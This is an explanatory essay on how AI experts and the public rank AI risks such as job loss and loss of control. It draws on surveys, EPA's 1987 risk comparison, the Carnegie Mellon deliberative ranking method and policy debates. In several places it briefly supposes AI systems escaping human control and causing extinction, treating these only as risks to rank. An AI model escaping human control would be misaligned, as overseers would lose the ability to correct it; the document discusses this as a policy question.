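Whether to correct for demographic differences such as gender depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to learn whether expertise changes opinions should compare experts with otherwise similar members of the public, but those who want to learn what the people who build AI think should preserve the field's mostly male make-up. Even that is hard with Pew's data, because Pew did not design its survey to measure the make-up of the AI workforce, and the gender balance of the experts who replied may differ from that of the field.

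### Education, income and the experts who did not reply

Education could account for more of the gap than gender does, since 86% of the experts had a postgraduate degree. The survey's published tables split the public by gender, age and ethnicity but not by education or income. As a rough guide, in the British figures on AI's benefits, comparing AI researchers with graduates instead of the whole public removes about a fifth of the gap over access to education and nearly a third of the gap over healthcare. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, however, education had no clear relation to how important people considered any of the seven values.

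The effect of income is harder to assess. Well-paid people can more easily get through unemployment or retrain, so they may worry less about job loss, even when it affects others. But many of the American experts were students, who may expect high salaries without earning them yet. To test this explanation, researchers would need to ask about savings and expected earnings as well as current income.

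The largest unknown is how the seven in eight invited experts who did not reply would have answered. If only about 11% of these nonrespondents were positive about AI's effect on the country, compared with 56% of respondents, the invited experts as a whole would be as doubtful as the public. If about 60% of nonrespondents were highly concerned about job loss, compared with 25% of respondents, the whole group would match the public on that question too. Differences that large are hard to believe, but smaller ones would still narrow the gaps. If 40% of nonrespondents were highly concerned about job loss, the figure for all invited experts would be about 38%, and the gap with the public would shrink from 31 points to 18.

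The public survey also has a nonresponse problem, because weighting corrects for traits such as age and education but not necessarily for attitudes to technology. All but 215 of the 5,410 respondents answered online. If people who avoid online surveys also distrust AI, the real gap is wider than published.

Pew could answer some of these questions with data it already has. It weights its public sample by education, so it could compare the AI experts with the postgraduates in that sample, separately for men and women. It also sent the experts three reminders and tested a $25 reward on 400 of them. People who reply only after several reminders or an offer of money probably resemble those who never reply. If these late repliers were more worried about AI than the experts who answered at once, nonresponse has probably made experts look more optimistic than they are.

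A new survey could ask doctors, lawyers and engineers who do not work on AI about the same seven concerns. They would resemble AI experts in education and income, and researchers could match them by age, gender and ethnicity. If these professionals worried about job loss as little as AI experts do, expertise in AI would not be the explanation. If they worried as much as the public does, the explanation would have to be something about working on AI or about the people who choose that work.

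## What US environmental regulators did with expert and public rankings

In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administered nine major laws but lacked the budget to meet all their goals. When its staff ranked environmental problems by risk, their ranking differed from the public's in opinion polls. The agency's priorities were closer to the public's ranking.

### Thirty-one problems and 75 members of staff

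For EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 career managers and specialists divided the agency's field into 31 problems, such as indoor radon, pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. They split into four groups, and each spent about nine months ranking the problems by one kind of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as damaged materials and poor visibility. They judged the risk that remained with existing controls in place, and deliberately ignored the cost of reducing each risk, any benefits that came with it, and whether people had taken it on voluntarily.

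Much of the ranking was guesswork by well-informed people. *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) gives the example of hazardous air pollutants. EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 of them, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the category. The 30 could have been a small part of the problem, or most of it if EPA had studied the worst chemicals first. Many of the scientists disliked guessing this way, though by the end they were confident in the relative rankings.

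In EPA Journal (1987), Frederick Allen, an EPA official who took part, compared the results with national polls. The Roper Organization conducted the polls from 1984 to 1986 and covered 15 problems. The table shows ten of those problems.

| Problem | Public rank (of 15) | EPA staff's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium or low overall |
| Water pollution | 2 | High for ecology and welfare, low for health |
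| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Outdoor air pollution | 4 | High or medium overall |
| Oil tanker spills | 5 | Mixed, or medium to low |
| Exposure to pollutants at work | 6 | High for health, low for ecology and welfare |
| Pesticides on food | 7 | High or medium overall |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health, low for ecology and welfare |
| Chemicals in consumer products | 11 | High for health, low for ecology and welfare |
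| Global warming | 15 | High for ecology and welfare, low for health |

The widest disagreement was over hazardous waste. The staff knew how worried the public was about it, so they double-checked their ranking. They agreed that some sites were very dangerous but found that few people lived close enough to be harmed. The public seems to have known this, and people were mostly not reporting fear for themselves. In the Roper polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" problem, but only 36% knew of a toxic waste problem in their own community and 16% thought one was close enough to threaten their health.

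Allen thought the public had less information than the staff, and that people overestimate dramatic dangers and underestimate familiar ones. But he recognised that the two groups had answered different questions. The staff had left out whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or controllable, which matters a lot to the public. Slovic's experts had similarly left dread out of their risk ratings for 30 hazards.

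Lack of information better explained why global warming came last in the polls. Allen predicted that people would rank it much higher once they knew more about it. The staff's judgment of that problem has proved sounder than the public's.

According to Morgenstern, who directed EPA's policy analysis office, the agency was putting little effort, relative to the risks, into indoor radon, other indoor air pollution, ozone depletion, global warming and pesticides. It was putting much more into waste sites and underground storage tanks, which the staff considered less risky. He did not conclude that the agency had its priorities wrong, because surface water pollution from factories and towns might look like a small risk only because EPA had spent so much on controlling it, and the risk could return if the spending stopped. This reasoning did not apply to hazardous waste, where the risk looked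 fairly low even without a long history of heavy spending.

### What a ranking by risk leaves out

EPA did not combine the four rankings, because it had no common scale for the four kinds of harm. No problem ranked high on all four or low on all four. Radon was among the worst threats to health but did little harm to ecosystems, while the staff judged global warming to be the reverse. Which of the two deserved more attention depended on how much a person cared about each kind of harm. Even within one kind, better data could not settle some comparisons, such as Morgenstern's question of whether a small risk of birth defects in future generations was worse than more stomach illness now.

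The lack of a common scale also made the results hard to summarise. In describing the same study, Allen listed accidental releases of toxic chemicals among the mixed or medium-to-low risks, while Morgenstern, who worked in the same office, listed them among the relatively high ones.

A ranking of problems also does not show which remedies work. Suppose one pollutant kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 100. If a million dollars would save two people from the first or 20 from the second, EPA would do more good by spending it on the second. Morgenstern accepted this, but he suspected that extra money would still do more in the neglected areas, because the first measures against any problem tend to be the cheapest and most effective. He admitted that EPA had not done the analysis to support his suspicion.

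Fischhoff and Willis add in *Adolescent Vulnerability* that cutting an inefficient programme saves lives only if the money goes to a better one, and usually nobody guarantees that it will. People who refuse to give up an expensive protection may therefore understand the numbers.

The staff's approach also hid who bore the risk. Suppose a waste site gives each of its 5,000 neighbours a 1-in-100 chance of a fatal cancer, and a household chemical gives each of 240 million Americans a 1-in-a-million chance. The site would kill 50 people and the chemical 240, so the chemical ranks higher, although each neighbour's risk from the site is 10,000 times each American's risk from the chemical. Allen asked whether a serious hazard to a few people from an identifiable source justified giving a problem high priority, but did not answer the question.

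### The 1990 review and its effects

William Reilly, who took over EPA in 1989, asked its outside scientific advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to review the staff's work. A committee of 39 people from universities, state government, industry and public-interest groups wrote the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990).

The committee praised the 1987 study for comparing the problems but found its list incoherent. EPA had based the 31 problems on its own programmes, so the list mixed pollutants with their sources, such as mining waste, and with groups of people exposed to them, such as workers. It also left out the loss of natural habitats and genetic diversity, which no EPA programme covered.

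Reilly had asked the committee to merge the rankings as far as possible, but it merged them only partly and did not combine health and ecology into one list. For ecology and welfare, it sorted problems into three levels. It put habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and climate change in the highest level because they affected very large areas and would take a very long time to reverse. It put oil spills and groundwater pollution in the lowest. For human health, the committee named only four problems for which the data firmly supported a high ranking: outdoor air pollution, chemicals at work, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water.

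The committee's first recommendation, of ten, was that EPA should act where it had the best opportunities to reduce risk, which partly answered the objection about remedies. The committee also wanted EPA to take ecological damage as seriously as damage to health, to base its plans and budgets on risk as far as the law allowed, and to collect better data. It favoured preventing pollution over cleaning it up, and recommended using market incentives and public information alongside regulation.

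The committee wrote that national resources must go to the problems that pose the greatest risks. It also wrote that public concerns reflect values such as justice and equity, which government has a duty to protect, and that science should not be the "sole determinant" of policy. It advised EPA to balance these considerations and to help the public and scientists understand each other, but gave no rule for cases in which the two groups still disagreed.

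In *Aiming Before We Shoot*, Reilly (1990) presented the review as the start of a national debate, and EPA Journal (1991) discussed whether the science was good enough to set priorities. But Reilly could not simply shift EPA's spending. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, pointed out that EPA worked under about a dozen environmental laws with differing standards and had little freedom to set priorities across them. Congress had written many of those laws in response to public concern, so they partly reflected the public's ranking.

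The advisers later began an update, which *The role of risk in environmental decision making* says was meant to produce a single list of risks to health and the environment, together with cost-effective ways to reduce them. In October 2000, 13 years after the first comparison, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works was still examining how EPA would use such comparisons in its *Comparative Risk Assessment* (2002) hearing. By then, campaigners were also using the 1987 study to argue for requiring cost-benefit analysis for all environmental rules, which goes well beyond what the study's staff had tried to show.

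Several states ran their own rankings. Washington State wanted a legislative programme, while Louisiana wanted opposing interest groups to talk to each other. In Vermont, whose secretary of natural resources had co-chaired the 1990 committee, a varied group of citizens spent a year studying the state's environmental problems. An informal survey had found that Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about radon and other indoor air pollution. The citizens' group ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle.

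The Vermont result suggests that the public can move towards expert opinion when they have time and information. It does not prove this, because the survey and the group involved different people, and the group's members may have started with unusual views. The state's budget remained closer to the survey results than to the group's conclusions.

### How the Carnegie Mellon method works

These exercises had no agreed procedure. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that this mattered little when the aim was to prompt discussion, but that a regulator who intends to act on a ranking needs a tested method. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had started developing such a method in the 1990s, after the White House science office asked for a way to set priorities among risks.

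As Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, set it out, the method is a form of deliberative ranking, in which a group studies common information, discusses it and then ranks the risks. Experts prepare the information, and lay people or other groups do the ranking. Versions differ slightly, but the usual steps are these:

1. Experts define the risks. The researchers' main test used 22 risks to pupils at a fictional school, Centerville Middle School, including food poisoning, lightning, asbestos and team sports. They grouped risks according to who could act on them, so accidents on the school bus were separate from accidents in private cars.
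2. Experts describe every risk on the same attributes in a short illustrated-style fact sheet. The school version covered deaths, illness and injury, the most deaths in one event, how far pupils and parents could control their exposure, how long harm took to appear, and how well science understood the risk. It gave low, high and best estimates for the numbers.
3. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks on their own.
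4. Participants also say how much each attribute matters to them. The organisers use these answers to calculate a second ranking, and participants consider why it differs from their first.
5. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
6. Each participant ranks the risks again and may depart from the group.

The calculation in the fourth step can be a weighted sum:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × xᵢⱼ

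Here xᵢⱼ is how bad risk i is on attribute j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight a participant gives that attribute. Suppose risk A scores 0.9 for deaths in an average year and 0.1 for deaths in the worst single event, while risk B scores 0.3 and 1. Someone who gives the average year a weight of 0.7 and the worst event 0.3 gets 0.66 for A and 0.51 for B. Someone with the opposite weights gets 0.34 for A and 0.79 for B. The two people can see from the calculation that they rank the risks differently because of their weights, even though they accept every fact on the sheets.

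This method addresses some of the objections to EPA's ranking. Participants supply the common scale through their weights. The sheets give the chance of death for both the average pupil and the pupil at highest risk, so a danger to a few is harder to overlook. They also describe qualities such as control and the potential for disaster, and participants decide how much these count. But the method still ranks problems rather than remedies, and the researchers deliberately left out the cost and feasibility of reducing each risk.

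It also gives considerable power to whoever writes the sheets. Fischhoff and Willis warn that any formal procedure favours people who are fluent in it, and that choices about what to measure reflect value judgments. For example, counting years of life lost instead of deaths raises the rank of dangers to the young.

### How far people agreed

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method on 218 risk managers, using the fictional school. The managers' rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from their weights, and most managers were satisfied with the process. Later tests used other risks and other groups, including 26 members of the American public who ranked ten threats to homeland security in 2012. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings at the start and end.

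| Test | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk managers, school risks | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Test including ecological risks | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Test in China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Groups in the United Arab Emirates | 0.17 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.93 |
| US public, security threats, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| US public, security threats, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| US public, security threats, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

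Agreement rose in every test, though the small rise in the second American group could be due to chance. These figures measure agreement within each set of participants, and the managers and the American public ranked different things, so the figures do not show that lay people ended up with the same order as risk managers.

Agreement can rise because people learned something or because they gave in to the group. Participants read the sheets before their first ranking, so the rise reflects the later steps, including the discussion. In a model predicting people's final rankings, the group's ranking had more weight than the person's own first ranking (0.66 versus 0.36 for the American public, and 0.65 versus 0.29 for the risk managers). The Americans said that the sessions had encouraged different opinions and that they had learned most from the discussion. Their answers are somewhat reassuring,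 though people who have conformed may well believe that they were persuaded.

Comparing the rankings of separate groups is a better check, because the groups cannot put pressure on each other. The three American groups' joint rankings had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.88 with one another. All three put pandemic flu first or second and cyberattacks and anthrax attacks in the last two places. Deaths and serious injuries mattered most to members, though they also considered other factors, and the average final ranking had a rank correlation of 0.83 with expected deaths.

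The groups disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which they placed first, third and sixth. Some participants thought it very unlikely because no terrorist had ever done it, and others thought it would happen sooner or later. Experts had not settled the question. Of the ten fact sheets, the one on nuclear terrorism had the widest range of estimates. The risk managers had also agreed less about a set of highly variable risks.

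The volunteers in these workshops were not a representative sample of Americans. They also gave up five or six hours for $100, which most people would not do. Their final rankings therefore reflect what a small group thought after unusual effort.

### Applying the method to AI

No study of AI risks appears to have used the full Carnegie Mellon method, but some have used parts of it. In the German survey, experts and the public rated scenarios on the same qualities, without discussion. The Delphi study let specialists revise their answers but had no public comparison group.

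The nearest model for an AI study may come from food safety. *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods* (Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann, 2018) had experts and laypeople rank food risks through both deliberation and surveys. The same design for AI could show how much of the gap between experts and the public in ordinary surveys remains after both groups study the same information.

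Preparing the sheets would be the hard part. Those for the ten security threats drew on more than 400 technical reports, and sheets for AI would need further attributes to cover harms such as lost work, constant surveillance and the loss of personal liberty. Researchers could start from recorded losses for AI-enabled fraud, but for human extinction they would have to present something like the conflicting estimates that AI specialists and superforecasters gave in the forecasting tournament, and let participants decide whom to believe. Judging by the results for nuclear terrorism, groups would probably agree fairly well about fraud and much less about extinction.

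## Whose ranking should guide AI policy

When experts and the public rank risks differently, a government that cannot act on everything has to decide whose ranking to follow. It could follow the experts or the public. It could also have experts judge how likely each harm is and the public judge how bad it would be. Or it could ask ordinary citizens to study the risks before ranking them. Most of the arguments for these four positions come from older disputes over chemicals and nuclear power. Job loss and loss of control are good tests of how well those arguments apply to AI.

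### Letting experts lead

*Breaking the Vicious Circle* (Breyer, 1995), by former US Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer, makes an influential case for expert rankings. It describes a cycle in which public alarm pushes Congress to act, and regulators with uncertain science then spend heavily on small dangers before addressing larger ones. Some US rules on benzene, an industrial chemical, cost about $180 million for each life they saved. A rule on sewage disposal aimed to save one life every five years, but it encouraged incineration, which would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year. Breyer proposed an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to set priorities across many programmes.

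Public alarm can also reinforce itself. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how people find a claim more believable the more often they hear it, partly because they treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence and partly because agreeing protects their reputation. *Misfearing* (Sunstein, 2006) adds that people neglect serious dangers as well as fearing small ones. Sunstein thinks governments should respond to citizens' values but not to their mistakes, and should rely mainly on cost-benefit analysis by experts.

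Some of the public's fear of AI may have grown in this way. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of the people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A fear learned from a film may still be correct, but its popularity is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

Breyer's argument is hard to apply to AI because AI risks have no equivalent of the death estimates for benzene. We have only surveys of experts, and these disagree. The AI experts Pew surveyed ranked job loss last of seven concerns. The AI risk specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave "inequality and unemployment" an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years even with practical safeguards, slightly more than the 9% they gave AI misalignment. Also, the relevant experts on employment are economists, not people who build AI.

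Breyer and Sunstein could reply that an expert agency would hire economists to study employment rather than take a poll, and would rank disasters by multiplying their probability by the damage. By that method, an AI catastrophe ranks high even if the sceptics are right. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38%. With about eight billion people alive, that is 30 million expected deaths, or nearly 400,000 a year. The AI specialists' estimate of 3% implies 240 million expected deaths.

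This is a good reply, but it shows that following the experts does not produce a single ranking. The German experts placed loss of control 18th of 71 when they rated risk directly, but a calculation of expected deaths could put it near the top. (Loss of control is not quite the same danger as extinction, which AI could also cause through deliberate misuse.) The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can check, which was less of a problem for benzene.

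An expert agency would also need permission to overrule voters. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, an analysis published by the Brookings Institution, concludes that most reform proposals conflict strongly with democratic responsiveness, the principle elected officials care about most when they design programmes. The US environmental regulators who ranked risks in 1987 faced this conflict because Congress had written many of their laws in response to public concern.

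### Giving the public's ranking its own authority

Supporters can defend public rankings without claiming that lay people are good at estimating probabilities. Someone who ranks a hazard highly because of dread, unfairness or lack of control, the qualities that Slovic studied, hasn't made an error that an expert could correct. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette emphasises consent, arguing that people who would bear a risk created by others should have a say in whether to accept it.

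The judgments of specialists in the study by Saeri and colleagues partly support the point about consent. The specialists judged AI users and other affected people to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. But they gave affected people little responsibility for reducing the risks, because these people have little power to do so. They assigned most of that responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI.

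In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) further argue against Sunstein that people's beliefs about risk grow out of their views of a good society, so an expert who dismisses those beliefs as errors also overrides the values behind them. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, point out that such worldviews also shape experts' assessments.

Sunstein replies that letting a worldview decide one's beliefs about a danger is itself a failure of reasoning. If people think a harmless chemical is deadly because they distrust industry, a government that bans it is acting on a false belief, whatever values lie behind it. Kahan and Slovic partly agree, conceding that democracies do not have to respect every such belief, however mistaken.

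Given that concession, the case for public rankings is strongest where the facts are uncertain, as with loss of control, or where the dispute is not mainly about facts. This is partly true of job loss, since both German groups expected AI to destroy many jobs but disagreed about how bad that would be.

A more practical problem is that the public has no single ranking. Yam described why 57% of Americans told Pew that AI's risks to society were high. Of these people, 27% mentioned a loss of human abilities and connections, 18% inaccurate information, 17% loss of control, 11% misuse and only 9% job loss. Yet when Pew listed job loss as a possible concern the year before, 56% of Americans were highly concerned about it. The loss-of-control category may be broad, since one person Yam quoted on the subject complained that society would be too slow to regulate AI.

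In these answers, nearly twice as many people brought up loss of control as job loss. The German public also rated loss of control as the higher risk (57 against 49). These findings undermine the common assumption that listening to the public means putting jobs first and leaving loss of control to specialists.

A poll is not enough to establish consent, however. Most Americans are not truck drivers, so they cannot accept unemployment on truck drivers' behalf, and they cannot accept a risk of extinction for people in other countries. Taking consent seriously suggests compensating people who lose their jobs, even if the country as a whole becomes richer. If people lost control of AI, compensation might come too late or be impossible, so the same principle favours preventing that loss.

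### Experts on likelihood, the public on value

It seems best for experts to estimate how likely each risk is and for the public to judge how bad it would be. The public's estimates of small probabilities are too unstable to use. After a change of answer format and examples, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million, which reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. But experts have no special authority on how bad it is to lose a job.

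The German ratings allow a rough trial of this approach. Each score is the likelihood rating, converted to a scale from 0 (will not happen) to 1 (will happen), multiplied by how negative the value rating is. For job destruction, the experts' likelihood rating of 57 becomes 0.785 and the public's value rating is −34, so the score is about 27 (0.785 × 34). The table shows the rank and score of six developments, with higher scores for those that deserve more attention.

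| In 10 years, AI ... | Public's ratings only | Experts' ratings only | Experts' likelihood, public's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervises our private life | 1 (40) | 1 (54) | 1 (41) |
| prefers certain groups of people | 4 (19) | 2 (49) | 2 (28) |
| destroys many jobs | 3 (25) | 6 (−2) | 3 (27) |
| independently writes news | 5 (18) | 4 (35) | 4 (21) |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 6 (17) | 3 (44) | 5 (19) |
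| can no longer be controlled by humans | 2 (27) | 5 (19) | 6 (17) |

Job destruction comes third in the combined ranking, although the experts alone would put it last. Loss of control is second on the public's ratings but last in the combined ranking, because the experts thought it unlikely. Differences of a point or two mean little, and even the gap between jobs and loss of control is only just larger than the likely error.

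The ratings are not real probabilities, and the value scale stops at −100, so it cannot distinguish an outcome most people would hate from one nobody could undo. Ranking the risks by expected deaths would probably move loss of control from the bottom of the list to the top. Splitting the task between experts and the public does not settle which calculation to use.

The split also assumes that experts can supply a usable likelihood, but they disagree about loss of control. The tournament's AI specialists gave extinction odds about eight times those of the superforecasters, so whoever picks the panel largely decides the result. A government could publish both estimates and let the public decide how cautious to be, since how to act on a wide range of estimates is a question of value. Experts would still supply the estimates, but the public would have a much larger role.

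Experts may also have a financial stake in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. In their survey, AI researchers at companies were more likely than other researchers to say that the public worries too much. This difference does not prove bias, but a government could reduce the risk of bias by also consulting economists and forecasters who do not work in AI.

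Sometimes nobody can measure how likely a risk is. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarise what experts believe, not how often such events occur, and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. Those definitions also contain value judgments. The study sets the threshold for a catastrophe at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which, taken literally, values a death at $100,000. The researchers acknowledge that the two thresholds may not be equivalent. Members of the public could set such thresholds before the experts estimate likelihoods, but the experts would still lack data.

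The split works fairly well for job loss, as long as economists estimate both the jobs lost and the jobs created. It works badly at present for loss of control, because the answer depends so much on which experts a government asks and how it measures harm.

### Citizens who have studied the risks

Ideally, a government would respond to what people would want if they had the facts right. An ordinary poll cannot measure that, but a well-run discussion might come close. Supporters of expert rankings and of public rankings both have reason to like this idea. Kahan and colleagues call for procedures that make regulation responsive to the public while keeping it rational and respectful of different worldviews.

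In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit organisation, asked 1,000 Americans, recruited to match the population, what they wanted to ensure so that AI would be safe. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond. Participants chose between two possible answers at a time and could add their own. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that there were 136 answers after moderation, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, and that participants had written all of the top five.

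The winning statement was that people should fully understand AI systems, because relying too much on something they do not understand is "a huge concern". The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, of which oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores. Among the 11 categories that described kinds of harm, misuse came first, poor performance and untruthfulness second, and "advanced AI" (which included systems taking over) third. The category that included lost jobs came sixth.

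The organisers concluded that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk. The results fit that conclusion, but they may partly reflect how the statements were worded. Few people would vote against "sufficient regulations". A statement that AI is dangerous and needs regulation like that of nuclear weapons finished third from last, although it also called for strong governance. The organisers had also removed statements they could not act on, including one opposing all work on AI.

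The exercise is a weak test of informed opinion because the voters received no common fact sheets and did not discuss their choices. Only six people, all volunteers, took part in the later discussion with OpenAI. The category scores are therefore more like another poll than like the deliberative rankings that Carnegie Mellon researchers developed for other hazards.

The small discussion brought out a concern that a vote could not. One participant feared that AI would become better than people at every decision, and that governments and others would come to rely on it until people lost control of their lives. The participant acknowledged that the decisions might be better. People could lose control in this way even if AI never disobeyed them, so a survey item about AI that "can no longer be controlled" might miss this concern.

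OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI needed more thorough evaluation and described its existing programmes, but it announced no specific change in response to the ranking. A later project had more direct results. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, about a thousand Americans helped write a set of principles that Anthropic then used to train a model. But they were deciding how AI should behave, not which risks deserve attention first.

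One objection to deliberation is that a few dozen volunteers have no mandate from anyone else. Another is that information does not always reduce disagreement. In an experiment by Kahan and others, people who were good with numbers did better at reading a table about a skin cream. When the same kind of table was about gun control, this skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Deliberation about a risk that is already partisan might therefore deepen the divide.

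An elected government can answer the first objection by treating a citizens' ranking as advice and giving public reasons for any decision to reject it. Running several groups separately would also show whether their rankings agree. Despite the second objection, AI may be a suitable subject, at least in the United States, because the parties' supporters largely agree on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They differ more on AI's environmental effects and competition with China, so groups might do better to start with human control and worker protection.

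### What the survey researchers recommend

Pew takes no positions on policy, but some other researchers who compared or ranked AI risks do. O'Donovan and colleagues put present public concerns ahead of speculation about future risks. They also want more public dialogue, and they want policymakers and journalists to seek out a wider range of researchers than the few who dominate the debate.

This combines much of the second position with some of the fourth. But it assumes that the public's concerns don't include the speculative risks. By 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that keeping AI under human control was important, so following public concern is no longer a reason for a government to set aside the risk of losing control.

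Saeri and colleagues are closer to the first position, since they offer their expert estimates as a guide to setting priorities. But their main recommendation, which depends little on the exact order, is to use regulation, legal liability, compulsory insurance or transparency rules. They doubt that voluntary action will be enough, because a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost alone while everyone shares the benefit.

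The Collective Intelligence Project made six recommendations, including that companies monitor the effects of AI after its release, share data on how people use it and create more forums for public input. None specifically addressed job loss or AI escaping human control, although both had appeared among the statements.

### How much policy depends on the choice

Experts and the public agree on whether to regulate AI. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 58% of the public and 56% of AI experts worried more that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 21% of the public had the opposite worry. The two groups differ by only two points on this question, compared with 39 points on whether AI will be good for the country. Many experts evidently expect great benefits from AI and still want more rules.

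The public also highly prioritizes both risks that divide the four positions. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) explains that they called these goals "extremely" or "very" important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

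These answers show broad support, but they don't show which of the top two goals people rank higher. Respondents could call every goal very important, and they didn't have to say what they would give up for either of the top two. The poll also had no matching group of experts.

Many measures would be worthwhile whichever risk ranked first. Saeri and colleagues point out that one AI model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so safeguards built into the model can reduce several risks at once. Better security for models and closer monitoring of how they behave would make sense whether a government worried most about misuse or about loss of control.

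Job loss is different because it can happen when AI works as intended. Testing a self-driving truck thoroughly does not help the driver it replaces. The measures that would help, such as retraining and income support, come from other parts of government and compete for money in other budgets. The choice between the four positions therefore matters most when a government has to divide its effort between job loss and control of AI.

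| Whose judgment leads | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Low priority, unless economists' forecasts are worse | Middling by rated risk, high by expected deaths |
| The public | High priority, though few people name it unprompted | High priority, and more people name it |
| Experts on likelihood, the public on value | High priority, because experts expect it and the public minds | Low on the German ratings, high if the scale allows for extinction |
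| Informed citizens | Unknown, since no group has ranked it after full deliberation | Unknown, and groups would probably disagree |

The second and third positions both favour helping workers. Only a ranking by AI experts alone gives a clear reason to neglect them, but that reason is weak because employment lies outside most AI experts' field. For loss of control, the choice of position matters less than how a government treats a small and disputed chance of enormous harm. Experts disagree about that chance, so choosing experts over the public would not resolve it.

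Even if people agreed on priorities, they would still have to decide who should carry them out. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI in 2026, up from 62% in Pew's 2024 survey, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how advanced AI develops. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations came first, ahead of the companies. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so other pollsters need to confirm this result, but it suggests that many people want experts involved as long as they are independent.

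Slowing AI development might address both job loss and loss of control by giving workers time to adjust and researchers time to make systems safer. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 63%, from a February survey, so this view is not just a reaction to September's news. But a slowdown would also delay AI's benefits, and experts expect far more of those than the public does. Two people who rank the risks identically could disagree about a slowdown simply because they expect different benefits.
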